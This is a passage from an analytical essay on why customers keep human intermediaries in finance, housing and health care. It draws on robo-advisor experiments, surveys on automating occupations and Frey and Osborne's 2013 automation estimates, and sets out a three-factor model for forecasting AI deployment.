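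Castelo and colleagues also measured how much people relied on an algorithm to predict a stock index. Reliance was 0.41 when share prices were described as the product of numerical indicators, but 0.22 when they were described as the product of feelings and intuition. Telling people that algorithms can create music and understand emotions raised the lower figure to 0.36. Much of the resistance therefore came from beliefs about what algorithms can do, which information could change.

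### Robo-advisor experiments from 2025

In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much an advisor should invest for them. The advisor was either a human banker with certified training or one of three versions of the robo-advisor FinBot. One version had no quality check, one had a certificate, and one came with a mathematical proof that it followed the client's preferences.

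| Advisor | Average amount invested |
|---|---|
| FinBot, no quality check | €51,700 |
| FinBot, certified | €54,500 |
| FinBot, mathematically verified | €56,000 |
| Human banker, certified | €59,700 |

Tausch and colleagues conclude that people showed no general preference for a human. But participants gave the human the most money, and the paper reports that difference as statistically significant. The paper describes the test as covering all three versions of FinBot, but the test's figures match a comparison with only the unchecked version. The certified FinBot is a fairer comparison because the human was certified too. Participants gave the human about €5,200 more than the certified FinBot, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 130 people in each group. The results are therefore consistent with a modest preference for people, but not a large one.

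Participants then learned that the investment had gained 10 percent a year or lost 3 percent. Those who heard about a loss rated their advisor's dependability at 3.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for those who heard about a gain. After a loss, trust fell at least as much for the human as for FinBot, unlike in the forecasting studies, where participants punished software more harshly for a bad result.

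*Human-Robo-advisor collaboration in decision-making* (Mahmud, Islam and Krishnan, 2025) reports an experiment in which 334 participants also tended to rely on robo-advisors. How much they did so depended on what they knew about the software's performance and on whether the advice described gains or losses. Neither experiment supports the idea that people refuse automated financial advice on principle, though people may accept it more readily when the money is hypothetical.

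### Objections that fade and objections of principle

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 US adults about automating 940 occupations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, participants gave two ratings to each occupation they saw, the first based on current AI and the second on imagined AI that did the job better than people and at a lower cost. The share of occupations the public was willing to automate rose from 30 percent in the first rating to 58 percent in the second. This suggests that much of the resistance is about performance and would fade as AI improved.

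About 12 percent of occupations remained off limits because people found automating them morally wrong. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reproduces some of the moral repugnance scores, on a scale from 1 to 7: 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers and 5.64 for marriage and family therapists, compared with 2.17 for file clerks. The off-limits occupations mostly involve care, therapy or spiritual leadership, and have little in common with arranging a mortgage. Therapists are the closest match among the cases here.

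These figures leave about 30 percent of occupations that people would neither hand over to better, cheaper AI nor rule out on moral grounds. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a reposted Harvard article, gives nuclear reactor operators and sports medicine physicians as examples of jobs people hesitate to automate. Participants may not have believed that AI would really outperform people in these jobs, or they may have wanted someone to be answerable, a concern that the survey's two categories don't capture well.

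The survey produced 23,570 ratings, or ten per person and about 25 per occupation. That is enough to estimate the overall shares, but estimated support for a single occupation could easily be off by 20 percentage points. Participants also judged whether society should automate a job, not whether they would use the service themselves. Riley adds that people may become less comfortable once automation happens.

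*Why (not) use AI?* (2025) sorts people's reasons for or against using AI into those that weigh costs and benefits and those that treat some uses as wrong in themselves. The second kind was most common for an AI elementary school teacher, at 30 percent, followed by an AI lawyer, at 22 percent. Even for these jobs, most of the reasoning might change if AI produced better results.

People who object to AI on moral grounds may hardly respond to evidence. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes research by de Mello and colleagues, who measured how strongly people saw AI as a moral matter. A score one standard deviation higher predicted 42 percent less use of AI, even when using it would have benefited the person. The researchers measured these views up to 573 days before the behavior, so low use can't simply have produced the objection. But something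 else, such as a person's politics or occupation, could have caused both.

### Distrust of people

Some customers distrust people more than software. *How likely are consumers to adopt artificial intelligence for banking advice?* (2021) describes a study by Annie Tubadji and colleagues, which used ING Bank data on 11,000 people in 11 countries. Fear of being cheated strongly increased people's preference for robo-advice. People were less receptive in places where social interaction was considered important, even after the researchers adjusted for the usual influences on adopting new technology. Eleven countries are too few to compare cultures with much confidence, and people who say they would use a robo-advisor may never open an account. Still, the findings suggest that distrust of people makes automated advice more appealing, while a preference for social interaction makes it less so.

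The fear of being cheated has some basis. Gervais and Thanassoulis cite evidence that over 12 percent of US financial advisors acquired a misconduct record between 2005 and 2015.

The trust term in the choice rule is therefore best understood as a difference:

*trust term = distrust of the software − distrust of the person*

Suppose a client's distrust lowers the value they place on the software by $400 a year and on a human advisor by $500. The term is −$100, so distrust favors the software even though the client doesn't fully trust it. A scandal among advisors could thus increase automation without any improvement in the software, and a scandal among AI providers could reduce it. Surveys that measure only trust in AI omit trust in human advisors, which the comparison also requires.

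### How the causes affect one another

The choice rule adds up the causes as if they were independent, but changing one often changes another. The hypothetical client with a $200,000 portfolio kept a human advisor because the causes added up to $1,600 a year, just over the $1,500 price gap. A guarantee covering losses from the robo-advisor's own errors would remove the $300 that came from liability.

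The promise should also reduce distrust, because only a firm whose software makes few costly errors can afford it. A firm that charges $500 a year can cover errors that cost the average client $20, but it loses money if they cost $600. If the promise also halved the client's $400 of distrust, the total would fall to $1,100, well below the price gap. A liability rule can have the same effect, as in Erlei's experiment.

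Regulation can reflect what voters want. Illinois bans AI therapy, and therapists are among the workers Americans least want to replace with AI. If voters' objections led to the law, repealing it would bring AI therapy few customers, and a forecast that treated regulation and preference as separate obstacles would count the same objection twice. But human therapists also stood to gain from the ban, so the law alone doesn't prove what the public wanted.

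Trust should change with experience more than preference does, as in Antoniou's model. But customers learn slowly about credence goods, and the results they see, such as a balance that falls in a bad market, can mislead them. In the FinBot experiment, a loss sharply reduced trust even though the researchers had told participants that market conditions were partly to blame, so software that gives good advice can still lose customers through bad luck.

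Firms also need to trust their customers. Lenders, for example, rely on what borrowers report about themselves. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025), participants reported a number that only they had seen. Higher numbers paid more, but participants were penalized if a check caught them lying. They exaggerated about as much to a machine as to a human when the rules for checking were clear, but more to the machine when the rules were vague. A lender might therefore keep a human reviewer to discourage false statements, whatever its honest customers prefer, although clear rules might work just as well.

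### Which causes are likely to weaken

The quality gap is the most likely to shrink, because better software reduces it directly. It will last longer where the work is physical, such as examining a knee.

Distrust of software will probably ease where customers can check the results themselves, as home buyers can with a quoted rate. Elsewhere, experience may not reduce distrust, judging by the Vanguard and KPMG surveys of investors.

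Contracts and insurance could weaken liability as a barrier to automation before courts settle who is at fault, as Doctronic's insurance and Nolla's contract with Utah suggest. But both cover low-risk services on a small scale, and a large loss could make insurers more cautious.

Some states, such as Utah, are loosening regulation of medical AI, while others, such as Illinois, are tightening it. The rules in finance and housing already allow most of the automated services, so loosening those rules further would probably change little.

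There is less reason to expect sellers' incentives to change on their own. Few sellers have the power to end commissions that airlines had, and even a legal settlement barely changed real estate agents' commissions.

The evidence that preference is weakening is the thinnest. But customers can leave without losing their preference, because a modest price difference can outweigh it, as it seemed to for many respondents in the American survey on video visits.

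## What the cases imply for forecasts of AI deployment

In 2013 two researchers at Oxford estimated a 98 percent probability that computers could take over the work of loan officers. In 2025 the United States still had about 283,000 loan officers, only 2 percent fewer than in 2010. However, the estimate was about what computers could do, and many of the reasons people still use intermediaries have little to do with what computers can do.

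### The 2013 automation probabilities

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, rated 702 US occupations. With a group of machine learning researchers, they first judged 70 of them by hand, asking whether existing equipment could do every task in the job if enough data were available. They then trained a statistical model to predict these judgments from nine features of each job, such as how much finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others it requires. The model turned the features into a score, *f*, and the score into a probability:

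*probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))*

A score of zero gives 50 percent, and the 98 percent for loan officers corresponds to a score of about 3.9.

To test the model, Frey and Osborne repeatedly trained it on half of the 70 judgments and had it predict the rest. Given one job that the group had called automatable and one that it hadn't, the model ranked the automatable job higher about 89 percent of the time. This shows that the group's judgments were consistent, but they could still have been wrong. Loan officers were among the 70, so the 98 percent probability of automation that the model gave them largely repeats the group's opinion. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* points out that the model also contradicted some of the judgments it was trained on. For example, it gave waiters a 94 percent probability, although the group had said that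 computers could not replace them. Frey and Osborne expected some disagreement because they considered the group's judgments fallible and wanted the model to correct them.

The table compares their probabilities with official job counts. The 2010 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by occupation*, and the 2016 figure comes from CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Real Estate Brokers and Sales Agents*. The latest counts include those in the bureau's *Loan Officers*, *Travel Agents* and *Real Estate Brokers and Sales Agents*.

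| Occupation | Estimated probability of automation | Jobs then | Jobs now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax preparers | 99% | 81,500 (2010) | No comparable count | Unclear |
| Loan officers | 98% | 289,400 (2010) | 283,000 (2025) | −2% |
| Real estate agents and brokers | 86% for agents, 97% for brokers | 444,100 (2016) | 532,200 (2024) | +20% |
| Personal financial advisors | 58% | 206,800 (2010) | More than 320,000 (2024) | +55% |
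| Travel agents | 10% | About 74,000 (2014) | 61,500 (2025) | −17% |

The job-outlook page *Tax Preparers* gives a recent figure of about 73,570 tax preparers. That figure probably leaves out the self-employed, so it can't be used to tell whether the occupation shrank.

Travel agents had the lowest probability of automation of the five occupations and the largest known fall in employment. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because most of the losses came before 2013 and Frey and Osborne were rating the job that remained, which was largely planning harder trips.

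Job counts are also a poor measure of automation. MBA Newslink's *MBA Chart of the Week* reports that mortgage industry employment fell 36 percent between the second quarters of 2021 and 2025, and that it closely tracks the volume of new loans. Low interest rates can therefore increase hiring enough to hide the effects of automation, while high rates can cause job losses that look like automation. Job counts also need to be compared with total US employment, which rose from 143.1 million in 2010 to 170.3 million in 2025, according to official figures in Fox 10 Phoenix's *The 10 fastest-growing jobs in America over the next decade* (2026). Loan officers' share of all jobs fell by about 18 percent over that period, though their number barely changed. The official forecast of 330,400 loan officers by 2020 was too high.

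### What Frey and Osborne did not predict

Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They left out wages, regulation and public acceptance, all of which they expected to affect the pace of automation. They also didn't count cases in which software takes over some of a worker's tasks and leaves more time for the rest.

Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* is best known for its estimate that 47 percent of US employment was in occupations with a probability of computerization above 70 percent. W3Schools' online tutorial *Job Replacement* presents this as a prediction that computers will take over 47 percent of all professions within two decades. Frey and Osborne are partly responsible for the misreading. They gave no firm date, but suggested "perhaps a decade or two" and said readers could treat the probabilities as a rough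 timeline. In lecture slides, Osborne describes the model as predicting "automatability by 2030."

"The Future of Employment" (2013) estimated which US occupations could be automated within "perhaps a decade or two". If that means two decades, the period runs until 2033, so it is too early to say that the estimates were wrong. Employment figures alone couldn't show that they were, because an occupation can be fully automatable and still employ many people. The nine job features used to make the estimates don't include whether a worker needs a licence, who pays the worker's commission or who is liable for mistakes. Some of them measure social skills, but a customer may want a human advisor even if a machine has the same skills.

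It also matters whether a forecast is about an occupation or a transaction. Frey and Osborne gave securities sales agents only a 1.6 percent probability of automation, and the occupation has survived. But online brokerages had already automated the placing of trades, once a large part of a stockbroker's job. A forecast of how people will buy shares needs to consider the transaction itself, because brokers can move to other work within the same occupation.

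### Why deployment could take decades

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They don't think it is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an essay about their paper, describes the four stages through which they expect AI to progress. In the mortgage market, the stages might look like this:

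- Invention produces a new method, such as a better way to train language models.
- Innovation turns the method into a product, such as Rocket's AI agent for borrowers.
- Adoption happens when a borrower or lender decides to use the product.
- Diffusion changes the organizations, laws and habits around it, for example when lenders, settlement agents and loan buyers all become able to handle electronic notes.

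Each stage depends on the one before it, but developers also need feedback from later stages to improve the product. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. AlphaZero got feedback as soon as each game ended. Self-driving cars have taken about two decades to develop, largely because developers had to collect experience on real roads. Feedback on retirement advice comes even more slowly.

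Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that counting users exaggerates adoption. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. They warn that benchmarks can mislead in a similar way. Passing the bar exam shows that an AI knows the law, which is only part of what a lawyer does. Some of this evidence is dated, because it concerns models such as GPT-4. Narayanan and Kapoor judged AI's effect on real software engineering to be modest, and AI has since taken on much longer programming tasks. Their point about feedback doesn't depend on those older models.

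In an essay written soon after ChatGPT appeared, the economist Eli Dourado similarly argued that the main obstacles to growth in housing, energy, transport and health care are legal and political, so better software won't remove them. He had once expected the internet to end real estate agents' hold on home sales, but it didn't.

The record of home sales supports Dourado on that point, and suggests that an intermediary can keep the fee after losing much of the work. But his main claim was about economy-wide productivity, and real estate is one example. A listings website also couldn't discuss a survey report with a nervous buyer or suggest a counteroffer. AI can do both, so it competes with more of the agent's job than the internet did.

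### Why AI could spread faster than earlier software

People who expect rapid change argue that AI could depart from the historical pattern. Second Thoughts suggests that AI may be flexible enough to fit into existing jobs, whereas firms had to reorganize work around earlier technologies. Competition might also force cautious companies to adopt AI or lose customers to those that adopted it early. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that safety concerns, liability and existing law will still slow adoption.

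The cases here add more specific reasons to expect fast deployment. Earlier websites gave customers forms and charts, but AI can hold a conversation. It can explain why a loan application failed, answer the same question five times without impatience, and respond to a worried investor at midnight. If customers want a human advisor mainly because a conversation calms them, AI could meet some of that need. The German bank's experiment doesn't rule this out, since its customers received an AI's recommendation but couldn't discuss it. Better conversation could therefore improve the advice and also make customers more willing to choose the automated version.

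Customers can also consult AI without the industry's consent. A discount real estate broker needs other agents to show its clients' houses, and an online lender needs permission to lend, but a borrower can ask a chatbot what is wrong with a mortgage offer without anyone's cooperation or permission. The large number of health questions people ask ChatGPT shows how quickly this kind of use can grow, even where the law reserves the final decision for a doctor.

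AI agents can also act on what they recommend, as Robinhood's trading agents do. An agent could compare dozens of mortgage lenders and fill out every application, which would remove much of the effort that borrowers now use a broker to avoid. Agents could also use websites designed for people, so firms might not have to build anything new.

These advantages are smaller where another party controls the final step. Schwab and JPMorgan Chase block outside agents that log in as the client, and no chatbot can authorize a controlled drug. Free advice doesn't necessarily make the purchase cheaper. A British borrower who chooses a mortgage with a chatbot's help can't claim the broker's commission as a discount.

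How fast customers adopt an automated service may depend mostly on how much of what it requires is already in place. Households took more than a decade to get the modems they needed for online stock trading, while remote mental health care grew rapidly within a year of the pandemic rule changes because patients already owned the phones they needed. Most potential customers of AI advisors also already have a device that can run them, so the modem is a poor precedent for how long adoption will take. The pandemic is also an imperfect precedent, because avoiding infection gave patients a reason to switch quickly that investors don't have.

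### What economists and official forecasters expect

Many economists expect AI to improve a great deal by 2030 without changing the economy much. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed five groups, including academic economists, employees of AI companies and members of the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same name, the 69 economists put the chance of moderate progress by 2030 at 47 percent. In that scenario, AI can complete coding tasks that take a person five days and run laboratories with some supervision. They put the chance of rapid progress, in which AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, at 14 percent.

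The median economist still expected annual growth of about 2.5 percent, while typical government and private forecasts were around 2 percent. Even with rapid progress, the median forecast was 3.5 percent, a rate the United States last sustained over a decade between 1992 and 2001. That extra percentage point would compound to make the economy 25 percent larger by 2050. The economists were also very unsure, and in the rapid scenario their 80 percent range for growth in 2050 ran from 1 to 7 percent a year.

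When economists explained their forecasts, some mentioned the decades that electricity and personal computers took to raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an aging population and political instability. Slow deployment is therefore only part of why they expected modest growth. The survey closed in February 2026, so it doesn't reflect AI progress later that year.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Better predictions of AI's abilities would therefore not resolve most of the disagreement.

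The Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest *Employment Projections* (2026) also show no collapse in jobs. The bureau expects the economy to add 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035. This is growth of 3.5 percent, compared with 10.9 percent in the previous decade, though Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) notes that other reports have linked slower job growth to lower immigration. The bureau expects the number of loan officers to rise by 1 percent and the number of travel agents to stay almost the same.

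Jobs further from the customer are projected to do worse. O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry*, which presents the same projections by occupation, lists insurance underwriters, brokerage clerks and loan clerks as declining, while personal financial advisors and loan officers grow slowly. Bank tellers are an exception. They deal with customers all day and are also expected to decline, but they mostly carry out choices the customer has already made. These projections are weak evidence against a sudden change because, as Frey and Osborne noted in 2013, the bureau's method assumes normal technological progress and leaves out breakthroughs.

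### A simple forecast with three factors

A forecaster can keep ability, supply and demand apart by multiplying three shares:

*share completed without a person = feasible × offered × chosen*

*Feasible* is the share of transactions that software could complete to an acceptable standard. *Offered* is the share of feasible transactions for which some firm lawfully sells an automated version that the customer can use. *Chosen* is the share of customers with access to that version who use it.

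Suppose software could handle 90 percent of a certain kind of transaction, firms offer it for half of those, and 30 percent of customers with the option choose it. Then

*0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.135*

so 13.5 percent of transactions take place without a person. These inputs are illustrative and don't describe any particular market. The next table changes them one or two at a time.

| Change | Feasible | Offered | Chosen | Completed without a person |
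|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% | 30% | 13.5% |
| Software can handle every case | 100% | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Every legal and supply barrier disappears | 90% | 100% | 30% | 27% |
| Customers become twice as willing | 90% | 50% | 60% | 27% |
| Barriers disappear and willingness doubles | 90% | 100% | 60% | 54% |

In this example, removing every legal and supply barrier doubles the share of transactions completed without a person, but nearly three quarters still involve one. Making the software able to handle every case would alone add only 1.5 percentage points. The deployment lag ends when most customers complete the transaction without a person. That can't happen while firms offer the service for only half of the feasible cases, because the share can't exceed 45 percent even if every customer who is offered the software chooses it. With the barriers gone, about 56 percent of customers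 would have to choose the software for the lag to end.

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes a study of whether firms could automate work with computer vision, which lets software interpret images. Firms could technically automate 80 percent of the vision tasks that workers do, but only 23 percent, measured by pay, were also cheap enough to be worth automating. A forecast based on feasibility alone would have predicted more than three times as much automation as was worthwhile.

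Tax returns give a rough idea of what *chosen* might be in a market without legal barriers. About 43 percent of US taxpayers file without a paid preparer. If software could handle 90 percent of returns and everyone had access to it, about 48 percent of those who could use it would be choosing to. The true figure is lower, because some self-filers pay an expert to answer questions and a few fill in forms by hand. It is still well above the 30 percent in the example, and people have had decades to get used to tax software.

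The formula's main weakness is that its factors affect one another. Better software makes more transactions feasible and also gives customers a better reason to choose it, so the 1.5 points in the table understate the value of progress in AI. If the improvement also raised *chosen* from 30 to 45 percent, the total would be 22.5 percent.

Firms tend to start where demand is strongest, so customers who gain access later may be less interested than those who had it first. If only 15 percent of the newly served customers chose the software, removing every barrier would raise the total to about 20 percent instead of 27. But competition between the new suppliers could lower prices, and people may become more willing to use the service as they see friends use it.

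Errors in the inputs multiply too. If the feasible share is between 80 and 95 percent, the offered share between 30 and 70, and the chosen share between 20 and 50, their product is between 5 and 33 percent. The chosen share is usually the hardest to estimate because few services are sold both with and without a person, as the grading of causes showed. A forecaster would learn more from one firm that sold a service both ways than from another benchmark showing that AI can do the work.

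Rare purchases add a delay that the formula leaves out. If households move about once a decade, roughly one in ten could try an automated home sale in any year. Even an excellent service would need several years before most people had used it or knew someone who had. Tax software faces less of this delay because households can try it every spring.

### Counting people and counting hours

A forecast of how many transactions involve a person doesn't predict how much work people do. The hours of human work depend on three quantities:

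*human hours = transactions × share involving a person × hours per transaction*

Suppose a lender makes 100 loans a month and each takes ten hours of a loan officer's time, for a total of 1,000 hours. If software completed 13.5 percent of the loans alone and nothing else changed, the total would fall to 865 hours. If every borrower kept a loan officer but AI halved the time per loan, the total would fall to 500 hours. The lender would have automated far more work in the second case, but all of its customers would still report in a survey that they dealt with a person.

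To some extent, automation is already reducing the work people do in these transactions without replacing them entirely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that firms may fully automate the underwriting of simple consumer loans while a loan officer still guides the applicant. It expects technology that speeds up loan processing to slow the occupation's growth. Domain Money's smaller advisor team is another example. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar change across the economy, with more and more jobs consisting of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it.

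Jobs can hold steady even when each transaction takes fewer hours, if the number of transactions rises enough. If cheaper loans led people to borrow twice as often, the lender in the example would need as many hours as before. That is unlikely for mortgages, because faster paperwork doesn't lead people to buy more houses, but it could happen with financial advice, which many households currently can't afford.

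Workers may also use the time they save to compete for customers. Real estate agents may have done this when websites reduced the work of finding a house, and loan officers paid by commission could do so too, pursuing the same borrowers as their rivals. AI would then do much of the work on each loan without lowering the price of the loan or the number of loan officers. Savings are more likely to reach customers where they can see and compare intermediaries' prices.

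A forecast of AI deployment should specify what it measures. The share of mortgages made without a loan officer, the hours of work per mortgage, the number of loan officers and the cost to the borrower could change at different speeds or in different directions.

### How much of the economy is involved

These intermediaries hold a small share of US jobs. Loan officers, real estate agents, personal financial advisors, travel agents and tax preparers hold about 1.27 million, or 0.75 percent of the total. Adding the roughly 440,000 securities sales agents counted in 2018 brings the share to about 1 percent, although many of them never deal with ordinary customers. Also adding all of the country's roughly 800,000 physicians would bring it to about 1.5 percent, but much of their work requires a physical examination or a procedure.

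The first five occupations make up a somewhat larger share of pay than of jobs, because financial advisors earn about twice the typical wage. Multiplying the number of jobs in each occupation by its median pay and adding the results gives about 1.1 percent of the equivalent figure for all workers. These estimates are rough and leave out insurance agents, lawyers who work for consumers and the office staff who support all these workers, so the true share might be two or three times as high.

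These transactions involve far more money than the intermediaries earn. A mortgage can be several times a household's annual income, and bad pension advice can cost a customer more than the advisor's fee. Automating the advice could therefore matter a great deal to customers while having little direct effect on employment. Even if all these transactions stayed human-mediated for another 20 years, AI could still transform most of the economy in that time.

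### Why firms and researchers may behave differently

Most of the evidence from these cases concerns households, which rarely make large purchases and can't easily judge the result. A firm that uses AI internally often repeats a task enough times to judge the results. For example, a lender that processes 100,000 applications a year can run its software alongside its staff, compare their errors and learn from the loans that default. The borrower sees only one decision, so underwriting can be a credence good for the borrower even though the lender can measure its quality.

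Firms also have less reason than consumers to pay for human contact. In the Brookings study, a firm automates a task when the software costs less than the workers who do it equally well. Its example is a bakery with five bakers, each of whom costs $48,000 a year and spends about 6 percent of the time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, too little to pay for a custom vision system, so the bakers keep doing them for reasons of cost rather than trust, liability or preference.

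That kind of cost barrier can fall quickly. The study estimates that if suppliers sold vision systems as a service to whole industries at competitive prices, automation would be cheaper than workers for as much as 88 percent of vision tasks, weighted by pay, up from 23 percent. A general-purpose language model is already a shared service of this sort, though a firm may still have to spend heavily to connect it to its records and procedures. Supplying automation at a larger scale would not persuade a home buyer who wants a familiar agent.

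Internal use has its own obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what employees know about how their firm works isn't written down. Privacy rules can also keep useful data away from a model. Employees may resist a tool that threatens their jobs, and the security specialists in the advice experiments gave little weight to an algorithm's advice even when it would have helped them.

Research varies just as much. A programmer who uses AI to write code can often test it within minutes and doesn't need a customer's permission, which is one reason people who expect rapid progress think AI could speed up its own development. A drug trial still has to wait for patients to respond, however quickly AI proposed the drug. Neither depends on whether home buyers like talking to a human agent. A bank could use AI to write nearly all its software while all its borrowers still spoke to a loan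 officer, so knowing only one of those facts would give a forecaster little basis for predicting the other.
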